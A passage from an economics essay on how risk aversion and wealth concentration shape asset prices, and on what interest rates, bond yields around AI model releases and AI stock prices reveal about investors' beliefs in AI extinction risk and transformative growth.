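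Stock ownership is less common outside the US. Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023) describes ownership rates in the UK, France, Germany and Canada as much lower. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone on Earth, and only about 4% of people live in the US.

The leading private AI companies have a mix of owners. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings that the *New York Times* reported in March 2025. Anyone with a broad index fund owns a small share of both companies through Microsoft and Google's parent, but has no say in how they are run. Fewer people can buy private shares directly, because US rules mostly limit such offerings to people with an income above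 200,000 dollars or a net worth above 1 million, excluding their home. Even counting homes, only 21.5% of families have a net worth of at least 1 million dollars, by Liverance's figures.

### Gambles on a lifetime's income

*Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Barsky, Juster and colleagues, 1997) measures attitudes to risk directly, using answers from nearly 12,000 Americans, most of them in their fifties, about a hypothetical gamble. Interviewers asked each person to imagine having a job that guaranteed their current income for life. They then asked whether the person would swap it for an equally good job with an even chance of doubling their income and an even chance of cutting it by a third. If the person accepted, the interviewer raised the possible cut to a half, and if the person refused, the interviewer lowered it to a fifth.

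Each pair of answers puts a person's $\gamma$ in a range. Someone with a $\gamma$ of exactly 2, for example, is indifferent to the first offer, because $\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-1}+\tfrac12\cdot(2/3)^{-1}=1$.

| Largest cut the person would risk | Implied $\gamma$ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a fifth | above 3.76 | 64.6% |
| A fifth | 2 to 3.76 | 11.6% |
| A third | 1 to 2 | 10.9% |
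| A half | below 1 | 12.8% |

Barsky and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to these answers and estimated an average risk tolerance of 0.24, equivalent to a $\gamma$ of 4.2. The arithmetic mean of $\gamma$ was 12.1. The two differ because of the harmonic-mean effect from the previous section, and the gap is large because some people are extremely cautious.

Respondents in the middle of the wealth distribution were slightly less tolerant of risk than those at either end, so tolerance did not rise steadily with wealth.

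The question's wording could have made people look more cautious than they are. It compares a job they have with a new one, so a dislike of changing jobs would look like a dislike of risk. People also answer inconsistently. *Imputing Risk Tolerance from Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) uses respondents who answered the question more than once to separate stable attitudes from passing error. It estimates an average risk tolerance of about 0.21 and a mean $\gamma$ of 8.2, with wide differences between people even after removing the error.

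Such error also makes any link with wealth look weaker. If half the variance in people's answers were noise, a true correlation of 0.2 between tolerance and wealth would appear as 0.14. The flat pattern Barsky and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a weak positive link, but a strong one should have been visible.

An Italian survey suggests the opposite. *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk* (Guiso and Paiella, 2008) uses a survey question about the most a household would pay for a security with an even chance of returning 10 million lire (about 5,000 euros) or nothing. Richer households were willing to risk more money, but a smaller share of their means. When consumption rose by 1%, absolute risk aversion fell by about 0.7%, whereas a constant $\gamma$ would require a fall of 1%. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a person who consumes eleven times as much as another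 has a $\gamma$ about twice as high. If that held across a whole economy, the market would look more cautious than the typical person in it. But the sum was small compared with a lifetime's income, and people are often so cautious about small gambles that the same degree of risk aversion would be absurd for large ones.

### What portfolios seem to reveal

Portfolios suggest a much stronger link than the surveys do. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) puts the bottom half's share of wealth at 2.3%. Dividing each group's share of stock by its share of wealth gives 1.57 for the top 1% and 0.26 for the bottom half, so the top 1% own six times as much stock per dollar of wealth. If the share of wealth held in stocks is proportional to $1/\gamma$, the bottom half would need a $\gamma$ six times as high to explain the gap. The ratio falls to 3.3 with the Federal Reserve's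 earlier figure of 1.1% for the bottom half's share of stock.

In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021) estimated preferences from portfolios far more carefully. They used Swedish administrative records, which cover households' financial assets, homes and incomes in unusual detail. They grouped middle-aged households by education, industry, birth cohort, wealth and the share of their portfolio in risky assets. For each group, they estimated the preferences that would make a model household save and invest as the real households did. The model included uncertain wages, housing and retirement accounts, and it separated risk aversion from the willingness to move consumption between years.

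Households' risk aversion, $\gamma$, averaged 5.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.47. It was somewhat lower among better-educated households and those with riskier wages, as one would expect if more risk-tolerant people choose riskier careers. But the differences were small compared with those in the American surveys. Households differed far more in patience and in their willingness to shift consumption over time than in risk aversion.

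This small spread comes partly from the method. Each estimate describes a group, so it hides differences between people within that group. The sample also included only households that already held risky assets outside their retirement accounts, which leaves out many of the most cautious. Even so, the study shows that people with similar risk aversion can have very different wealth and portfolios, once a model accounts for their wages, pensions and savings habits.

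Similarly, lower estimates of $\gamma$ for stockholders cannot show that they are bolder than non-stockholders. Mankiw and Zeldes found that stockholders' consumption was more volatile than other people's and moved more closely with the stock market. Because stockholders bear more risk, a lower $\gamma$ can explain the high return they demand. *Long-Run Stockholder Consumption Risk and Asset Returns* (Malloy, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2009) estimates $\gamma$ at around 10 for the wealthiest stockholders, using their consumption over several years. The method behind these estimates depends on people having adjusted their holdings until they were content with them, and someone who owns no stock may not have done so.

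The widely cited *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Vissing-Jørgensen, 2002) estimates how much people shift consumption towards the future when returns rise. Using US spending surveys, it puts this elasticity at 0.3 to 0.4 for stockholders and 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, with much lower values for people who held neither. In the simple utility formula the elasticity equals $1/\gamma$, which would give stockholders a $\gamma$ of about 3 and bondholders a $\gamma$ of about 1. Bondholders would then be less averse to risk than stockholders despite owning the safer asset, so the estimates make more sense as evidence about the timing of consumption than about risk aversion.

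In Guvenen's *A Parsimonious Macroeconomic Model for Asset Pricing* (2009), only 20% of people can own stock. Everyone has a risk aversion of 6, but non-stockholders are less willing to let their consumption vary over time. They smooth it by trading bonds with stockholders, who end up bearing most of the economy's risk. The model reproduces a high reward for holding stock and a very unequal distribution of wealth without assuming that stockholders are more tolerant of risk.

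### Why the rich might hold more stock anyway

If owning stock takes a fixed amount of money, time or attention, people with little wealth will stay out regardless of their $\gamma$. Under the earlier portfolio rule, putting the best share of wealth into stock is worth $e^2/(2\gamma\sigma^2)$ a year for each dollar of wealth. With an excess return of 6.8%, a standard deviation of 15% and a $\gamma$ of 8, that is about 1.3 cents. A family with 3,000 dollars would gain 39 dollars a year, and one with 300,000 dollars about 3,900. If taking part costs 50 dollars a year, the first family owns no stock and the second puts 38% of its wealth into it, although both have the same $\gamma$.

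In another 2002 paper, *Towards an Explanation of Household Portfolio Choice Heterogeneity*, Vissing-Jørgensen estimated that a cost of 50 dollars a year to own stock would explain the choices of half the Americans who owned none. Such a cost cannot explain why some wealthy households own no stock, or why richer stockholders tend to hold a larger share of their wealth in it.

Uninsured risks, such as losing a job or facing a large medical bill, also give people good reason to keep their savings safe. Guiso and Paiella found that people with less certain incomes or less access to credit were more averse to the hypothetical security. Veronesi (2019), in *Heterogeneous Households under Uncertainty*, notes that a social insurance programme could therefore raise average risk tolerance without changing anyone's underlying preferences. Much of poorer people's caution would then reflect their circumstances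 rather than their preferences.

Founders at the top of the wealth distribution who hold nearly all their wealth in one company may not be exceptionally tolerant of risk. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found that private business owners earned no more on average than investors in listed stocks, despite being much less diversified. A high tolerance for risk explains why someone would accept more risk for a higher return, but not for the same return. The owners may value independence or overestimate their chances of success. Tax can also discourage them from diversifying later, since, as Beren points out, selling shares that have risen a great deal triggers a tax on the gains.

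Even a well-informed investor's portfolio depends on more than their own $\gamma$. In Veronesi's model, an investor whose $\gamma$ stays at 1 borrows to buy stock when the economy is weak and lends when it is strong, because the reward for risk is lower in good times.

### When wealth itself changes the attitude

People may also become more tolerant as they get richer. If the first part of consumption goes on necessities, a poor person has little room to absorb a loss. Suppose everyone in the hundred-person economy needs 0.3 units to survive and has the utility function

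$$u(c)=-\frac{1}{c-0.3}.$$

Relative risk aversion is then $2c/(c-0.3)$. Each of the ninety, consuming 0.5, has a $\gamma$ of 5, and each of the ten, consuming 5.5, has a $\gamma$ of 2.1. Adding up their absolute risk tolerances gives the market a $\gamma$ of 2.86, well below the headcount-weighted harmonic mean of 4.40.

Equalising wealth in this example would leave the market's $\gamma$ at 2.86, because if everyone consumed 1, everyone would have a $\gamma$ of $2/0.7$. Redistribution makes the rich more cautious and the poor bolder, and here the two effects cancel exactly. By contrast, when people had fixed $\gamma$s of 2 and 8, equalising wealth raised the market's $\gamma$ from 3.02 to 6.15. To infer what prices would reveal if wealth were equal, one therefore needs to know whether wealth caused the tolerance, not only that the two are correlated.

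The evidence is divided on whether wealth makes people less averse to risk. *Twin Picks* (Calvet and Sodini, 2014) compared the portfolios of Swedish twins, who share much of their upbringing and, if identical, their genes. The richer twin tended to put a larger share into risky assets, which suggests that wealth does reduce risk aversion. *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2008) followed American households over time and found that changes in wealth hardly affected the share they held in risky assets. Many households left their portfolios alone, so wealth could still affect risk-taking, but slowly.

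The survey gambles avoid the problem of neglected portfolios. *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?* (Sahm, 2012) used about 12,000 people's answers over a decade and found support for a constant $\gamma$. Risk tolerance shifted with age and the state of the economy, but lasting differences between people accounted for over 70% of the systematic variation. This suggests that if the rich are more risk-tolerant, they probably were before they became rich.

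### How the bold become rich

Lasting differences in risk tolerance would be enough to link tolerance with wealth, because people who take more risk earn more on average when risk pays. Veronesi shows that, with any spread of risk tolerance in the population, the more tolerant people's share of total wealth grows as the stock market rises.

Suppose people with a $\gamma$ of 2 and people with a $\gamma$ of 8 start out equally rich and spend the same fraction of their wealth each year. If the excess return stays at 6.8%, the first group invests 151% of its wealth in stocks and the second invests 38%, as before. The median growth rate of the first group's wealth is then about 5.3 percentage points a year higher. The first group would typically be twice as rich as the second after 13 years and eleven times as rich, as in the hundred-person economy, after 45.

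Luck can delay this for a long time. After 13 years there is still about a 13% chance that the bolder people are the poorer ones, because a bad run in the stock market hurts them more. Wages, inheritance and deaths also weaken the process. Many people are rich because they earned high salaries or had rich parents, neither of which requires a taste for risk.

Business risk affects the wealth distribution differently from stock market risk. When many people each bet on their own company, some become very rich and others lose most of what they had, so risk-tolerant people end up near both ends of the distribution. That could help explain why Barsky and colleagues found the lowest risk tolerance in the middle. It would also weaken the overall correlation between wealth and risk tolerance, even if the very richest were unusually risk-tolerant.

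Recent growth in top fortunes is consistent with selection for risk tolerance but does not prove it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%. People who took more risk would have gained more over those years, but so would people who happened to have founded or inherited a company that did well. Wealth can also change quickly. Liverance reports that US households' stock holdings rose by 10.7 trillion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If that gain was divided in the same way as directly held stock, about half of it went to the top 1%.

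### How strong is the link?

The effect on the market's $\gamma$ depends on how closely tolerance tracks consumption and on how much people differ in each. If both follow a lognormal distribution (a common shape for incomes, with a long upper tail), then

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{market}}}=\overline{\left(\frac1\gamma\right)}\times e^{\rho\,\sigma_c\,\sigma_\tau}.$$

The first term on the right is average tolerance by headcount. $\rho$ is the correlation between the logarithms of consumption and tolerance, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\tau$ are the standard deviations of those logarithms. $\sigma_c$ has to be about 1.41 for the top 10% to account for 55% of consumption, as in the hundred-person economy. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro's estimates imply a $\sigma_\tau$ of 0.73, while those of Calvet and colleagues imply about 0.09.

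| Correlation between consumption and tolerance | Market $\gamma$, American survey spread | Market $\gamma$, Swedish portfolio spread |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 0 (same as headcount) | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

In the hundred-person economy, weighting by wealth cut $\gamma$ roughly in half. Halving it with the American spread would take a correlation of about 0.7, far stronger than the survey gambles support. A correlation between 0 and 0.2 seems more reasonable, and at 0.2 the market's $\gamma$ is about a fifth lower than the headcount figure. The Italian evidence makes even the sign uncertain. With the Swedish spread, the correlation barely matters because people are too similar for weighting to change the average much. Since consumption is less concentrated than wealth, both columns probably exaggerate the effect for an economy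 where the top 10% hold 55% of wealth.

The largest uncertainty concerns the very rich. Suppose everyone has the average American tolerance except the top 1%, whose $\gamma$ is 2. In this distribution the top 1% account for 18% of consumption, so the market's $\gamma$ falls to about 3.9, while the headcount figure stays at 4.8. A correlation of 0.2 across the whole population would have an equally large effect. An ordinary survey would probably miss the effect of the top 1%, since a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten people from that group.

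## What do asset prices say about AI catastrophe?

Suppose a bank offered a contract that pays a million dollars if AI causes human extinction next year. The bank could safely sell it for a cent because it would never have to pay, but people would have no reason to buy it even at that price, because they would not be alive to collect. The contract is therefore worth nothing, however likely people think extinction is.

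The stochastic discount factor $M$ is zero after extinction. Andrews and Farboodi note that this violates the standard assumption in finance that $M$ is above zero in every possible state. Economists usually assume this because otherwise people could get for free something that might pay off. But the assumption makes sense only if somebody is alive to enjoy the payoff.

Extinction risk can still affect prices, but only by making it less likely that a future payment will reach anyone. If $q$ is the probability of extinction before some date, an asset that pays $Y$ on that date costs

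$$\text{price}=(1-q)\times E[M\,Y\mid\text{survival}].$$

The factor $1-q$ is the same for every asset that pays on that date, so it cancels in the ratio of any two of their prices. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a test. If the ratio changes, people must have changed their minds about something other than the probability of extinction.

Survivable disasters are different because people can collect on contracts that pay out in them. But the price of such a contract depends on both the disaster's probability and people's $\gamma$, so we can't infer either from the price alone, as with the earlier contract that cost 0.04.

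Adding extinction makes the problem harder. In the earlier economy with no growth or impatience and a $\gamma$ of 2, a 1% chance that consumption halves raised the price of a safe bond from 1 to 1.03. If there is also a 3% chance of extinction, the price falls back to $0.96+0.01\times4+0.03\times0=1$, the same as with no risk. Even if we also know that the disaster contract costs 0.04, we have only two prices from which to infer three unknowns, $\gamma$ and the probabilities of the two events. The same two prices would arise if $\gamma$ were 1 and each event had a 2% chance.

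### Extinction and the interest rate

Extinction risk should show up most directly in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that people have less reason to save if they expect to be either dead or much richer. Borrowers must then offer a higher rate to attract the savings they need.

The argument starts from the price of a safe bond that pays one unit next year. Let $\delta$ be the annual probability of extinction and $\beta$ a person's patience. The price is

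$$\beta\,(1-\delta)\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{c_{\text{future}}}{c_{\text{now}}}\right)^{-\gamma}\right].$$

The interest rate is approximately minus the logarithm of this price, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If consumption growth follows a lognormal distribution, the result is

$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g-\tfrac12\gamma^2 s^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is average consumption growth, and $s^2$ is the variance of that growth. (Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in $\rho$, but this version separates it.) The last term is negative because people save more when their future is uncertain.

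The table shows how much three changes in beliefs would move the interest rate, in percentage points.

| Change in beliefs | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual extinction risk rises by 1 point | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expected annual growth rises by half a point | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Standard deviation of growth rises from 2% to 4% | −0.06 | −0.24 | −3.8 |

With a $\gamma$ of 2, an extra percentage point of extinction risk raises the real interest rate as much as an extra half point of expected growth. An economist who saw only the rate could not tell whether people had come to expect a higher risk of extinction or faster growth.

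The effect of extinction risk on interest rates doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or on the value-of-life ratio $v$, which determines how much risk of death a person would accept in exchange for higher consumption. Suppose two people both think there is a 1% chance of extinction each year. One finds that risk acceptable given the benefits of AI, while the other would give up half their income to stop AI development. Both have the same reason to save less, and both want an extra percentage point of interest.

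An interest rate can reflect a belief that extinction might happen, but not consent to the risk, because someone who objects to it cannot reduce it by buying or selling government bonds. A low rate does not show tolerance either, since people who thought extinction impossible would also accept a low rate, however much they would hate the risk if they believed in it.

### How much extinction risk could today's rates contain?

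In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

For their main example of transformative AI, they assumed economic growth of 30% a year. With impatience of 1% and a $\gamma$ of 1, an increase in annual growth from 1% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 2% to 31%. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He took this as evidence that markets did not expect explosive growth soon, but added that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

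The rate is much weaker evidence about a moderate risk of extinction. Suppose people expect consumption to grow by 1% a year, and ignore impatience and uncertainty. With a $\gamma$ of 1, growth accounts for 1 percentage point of the 2.75%, which leaves 1.75 points for extinction, or a 41% chance over 30 years. With a $\gamma$ of 2, only 0.75 points remain, or a 20% chance. With a $\gamma$ of 2.75, nothing remains. Impatience would leave less room for extinction and uncertainty would leave more, so people could seriously fear extinction, or not fear it at all, at the same rate.

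More extreme beliefs are easier to rule out. If investors generally thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within five years, that belief alone would raise the five-year real interest rate by about 14 percentage points.

Chow and colleagues also tested whether real rates respond to growth expectations. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with professional forecasts for 89 countries. Many earlier studies had instead estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be misleading when inflation is changing quickly. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates tended to precede faster growth. This supports the growth term in the formula, although no country in the data has experienced anything like 30% annual growth.

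Even in theory, growth lowers the value of future consumption only if people's marginal utility falls as they get richer. Marginal utility could stay high if AI brings a constant supply of desirable new products, or if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In either case, explosive growth might hardly affect interest rates, but the risk of extinction would still raise them.

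Investors who expect extinction also have little incentive to correct the price. Normally, a trader who spots a mispriced asset can profit when others discover the error. Someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend the money now, but they gain only a few years of higher consumption if they are right and have to repay the loan if they are wrong. They could make a trading profit if other investors became more worried before the end, but that is a bet on other people's opinions. Borrowing limits also restrict how far they can move the market.

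Wealth weighting also applies to these beliefs. Suppose everyone in the hundred-person economy has a $\gamma$ of 1. The ten rich people think the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, and the other ninety think it is 2%. The risk of extinction then adds about 0.96 percentage points to the interest rate, whereas the average belief, counting each person equally, is 1.81%.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

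The level of interest rates depends on much besides AI, including government borrowing and central bank policy. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at how bond yields changed around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A yield is the annual return a bond offers at its current price, so yields fall when bond prices rise.

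Bond yields fell around the release of impressive AI models, although they should rise if AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks after a release. It typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

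Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether chance could explain the pattern. In the first test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. In the second, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. For the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, the tests gave p-values of 0.039 and 0.080, after correcting for the number of bonds examined. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if releases had no effect.) With 30 days on each side, the p-values rose to 0.132 and 0.150. The evidence is therefore reasonably good for the shorter window but weak for the longer one.

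They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group of 17, for which the corrected p-values in the shorter window were 0.007 and 0.030. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount.

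If investors were simply reacting to the speed of progress, yields would probably have risen around the 13 apparently disappointing releases. They did not, but those releases may not have been bad news overall. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The results held up fairly well when Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three made the results statistically insignificant. With only 30 dates, a few unrelated events can greatly affect the results. One release date, for example, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

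### What the fall in yields could mean

In the interest-rate formula, a lower yield could mean lower expected growth, a lower probability of extinction or more uncertainty. To separate uncertainty from the other two, Andrews and Farboodi looked at the interest rates that bond prices imply for periods starting ten years ahead. In their model, greater uncertainty about long-run growth would lower rates more at longer horizons. They found almost no such pattern, but rates overall fell by 0.098 percentage points per release.

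They then translated this fall into beliefs in two ways. If it came entirely from growth, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 points per release, assuming a $\gamma$ of 2. If it came entirely from extreme outcomes, which here include both extinction and a future of unlimited plenty, the annual probability of such outcomes fell by 0.098 points.

The growth figure is half the figure for extreme outcomes only because they assumed a $\gamma$ of 2. With a $\gamma$ of 8, the growth figure would be 0.012 points, and the figure for extreme outcomes would stay the same.

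Both figures become hard to believe when multiplied by 30. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points in about three years, wiping out most of the growth that a rich country normally expects. Alternatively, the annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at least that high. Investors in late 2022 would then have seen at least a 26% chance of extinction or unlimited plenty in the decade starting ten years later. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may seem surprisingly large.

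Their ratio test is also evidence that a change in extinction beliefs is not the whole explanation. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. Around the releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of about nine years or more. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so a change in its probability alone could not have moved the ratio. Investors may have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

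Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found a similar decline using a different measure. They estimated the real short-term interest rate that investors expected once temporary disturbances had passed, and added up its changes over three-day windows around AI releases in the first half of the 2020s. The total decline was 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across four versions of the estimate. They drew on the same research for their dates, so this evidence is not fully independent, but it shows that the result holds with a narrower window and an adjustment for risk premiums.

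Over the whole period since 2020, however, estimates of the same long-run rate rose by about one percentage point. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the increase, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings accounted for none. Because rates fell on the days when AI news arrived, the overall rise doesn't by itself show that investors increasingly expected transformative AI.

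The type of model may matter too. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI news always changed beliefs about growth or extinction in the same direction, the two kinds of release would probably not have opposite effects. The difference might instead reflect who profits from each kind of model.

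### When different people price bonds and stocks

All these estimates assume that one representative agent prices every asset. Since many people own no stock, the people who determine the safe interest rate may differ from those who determine stock prices. AI could then make the economy grow faster while making many bondholders poorer.

For example, suppose everyone in the hundred-person economy has a $\gamma$ of 2 and no impatience, and AI is certain to raise total consumption from 100 to 111 next year. All the gains go to the ten, whose consumption rises from 55 to 66, while the ninety stay at 45.

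In complete markets, the ten would borrow from the ninety and share the growth with them through interest payments. Everyone's consumption would grow by 11%, and the interest rate would be 23%. But if the ten cannot pledge their future gains, nobody will lend to them. The ninety then have nobody to lend to, so the interest rate falls until they no longer want to save. Their consumption isn't growing, so that rate is zero. An economist who assumed a representative agent with a $\gamma$ of 2 would conclude that investors expected no growth.

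Here the interest rate depends only on the poorer ninety, so the wealth-weighted average from the complete-markets theorem does not describe it. Chow and colleagues discuss a related model in which the rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. In their simplest case, this person's consumption grows along with the economy, so faster growth still raises the rate, but that prediction fails if the growth goes to somebody else.

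Caleb Maresca developed a full model of this kind in a 2026 paper. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from stocks, rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca's explanation, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, is that people who live on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save as much as they can before AI makes their work less valuable. They put the money into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down.

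With a $\gamma$ of 2, the standard formula implies that 9 extra percentage points of growth would raise the interest rate by 18 points, but in Maresca's model the rate falls. Low bond yields therefore cannot show that investors expect little from AI unless we also know whether bond buyers will share in the gains.

An earlier model, in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), led to nearly the opposite result. It assumes that households will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives. People therefore race to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a passage that Blockworks reproduces, Maresca describes the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether ordinary savers can buy assets that give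 them a claim on AI's output.

The yield declines first appeared in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), and other economists have since offered further explanations. Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI gains go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of their money and so push rates down. In that case, rates could fall without anyone expecting lower consumption.

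Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that AI growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in that cost, which makes this explanation less likely. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which of the other explanations is right.

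### AI stocks as insurance against AI

Chow and colleagues consider stock prices a more ambiguous signal than interest rates, although stocks are more directly connected to AI. Extinction would make stocks worthless, while rapid growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, which have opposing effects on stock prices. Around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia showed a lasting change beyond their usual movements.

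Another reason for caution, according to Chen, is that people might buy AI stocks because they fear AI. In the survivable upheaval described earlier, total consumption jumps by 50% but the typical household's consumption falls by 25%. Chen assumes a $\gamma$ of 4, so each unit of consumption becomes 3.2 times as valuable to the household. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Since total dividends also grow by half, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%.

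For every unit of dividends paid today, AI stocks therefore provide about 10 units of value in the upheaval ($3.2\times3.2$), compared with about 3.8 for other stocks. Even a small chance of upheaval can make AI stocks much more expensive. The table shows Chen's results for the price of each kind of stock as a multiple of its annual dividend.

| Annual chance of an AI singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
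|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Chen uses "singularity" to mean a sudden leap in AI's productivity that leads either to the survivable upheaval or to extinction. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. Nearly all of this premium comes from the demand for insurance. If the household could buy a stake in private AI companies and share fully in the growth, Chen's formula would put AI stocks at only about 1.04 times the price of other stocks per dollar of dividends.

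The ratio is lower in the last row because survivable upheavals are less likely. When 20% of singularities cause extinction, a 1% annual chance of a singularity means a 0.8% chance of a survivable upheaval and a 0.2% chance of extinction. Compared with the row that has a 0.8% chance and no extinction, the extra 0.2% chance of extinction lowers the prices of both kinds of stock by about 3% and leaves the ratio at 1.7. Relative stock prices therefore contain almost no information about extinction risk, as the ratio test implies.

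Chen notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many AI and technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak evidence of demand for insurance, because some of the difference reflects higher earnings, and investors who simply expected AI companies to be very profitable would also have bid up their shares.

### An investor who would rather stop AI

Chen also considers whether the household would stop AI development if it could. In this version of the model, a survivable singularity has a 70% chance of turning out well for the household and a 30% chance of cutting its consumption by 25%. The household starts with 70% of total consumption. In the good outcome, total consumption grows by half and the household receives all of it, so its consumption more than doubles. A singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, and blocking AI would reduce the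 household's consumption by 1% forever.

With a $\gamma$ of 10, the household blocks AI. Once a survivable singularity arrives, the gamble is as bad for this household as a guaranteed 14% cut in consumption. For someone with a $\gamma$ of 2, the same gamble would be as good as a guaranteed 38% increase. The gamble would break even at a $\gamma$ of about 5.

If the household could trade claims on private AI companies, its consumption would rise by 50% in either outcome and it would let development continue. It therefore objects to a loss it cannot insure against, rather than to AI itself. The same household's trades set the price of AI stocks. Its fear of that loss makes it want to stop AI and, as long as it can't stop AI, makes it willing to pay more for AI stocks.

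Chen discloses that AI generated the paper, apart from a preface and most of an appendix. Chen picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few mistakes by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that Proposition 3, the general result behind the blocking example, is wrong as written and holds only when there is no extinction risk.

The example includes a 5% chance that a singularity causes extinction, which is given a utility of zero. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the model's formula gives every level of consumption a negative utility, so extinction counts as better than being alive. Removing extinction from the calculation avoids this problem and doesn't change the household's decision. The household would then pay up to about 1.2% of its consumption forever to block AI. The example is therefore sound for survivable upheavals, but it cannot show how much extinction risk anyone would accept.

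Government transfers could replace some of the missing insurance. In a more extreme case, Chen supposes that total consumption grows tenfold but the typical household's consumption halves. If the government taxed 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wasted over a quarter of the proceeds, the household would still have 3.5 times its original consumption. People who expected such transfers would have less need for AI stocks as insurance, so the price of those stocks would fall even as people became more willing to let AI development go ahead.

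## Does investment in AI show how much risk investors accept?

The household in Chen's model buys AI stocks as insurance while wishing that AI development would stop. Even investors who want no insurance have a reason to do the same, because they receive the profit from an investment while almost all of the danger it creates falls on other people.

### A cent of risk for a dollar of profit

Suppose a project adds one in a billion to the probability of human extinction, and an investor can make one dollar by funding it. Comparing the two requires a money value for a small risk of death. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, explains that economists usually infer this value from what people will pay to reduce such risks. If people will pay 10,000 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, they implicitly value a life at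 10 million dollars. At that value, the added risk to the investor's own life is equivalent to losing one cent, so funding the project leaves the investor 99 cents better off.

The project also costs every other American a cent, or 3.3 million dollars across 330 million people. Someone deciding for the whole country would reject it unless it brought in at least that much.

An observer would learn very little from seeing the investor take the dollar, because almost anyone would take it. A self-interested investor would refuse only if they valued their own life at more than a billion dollars.

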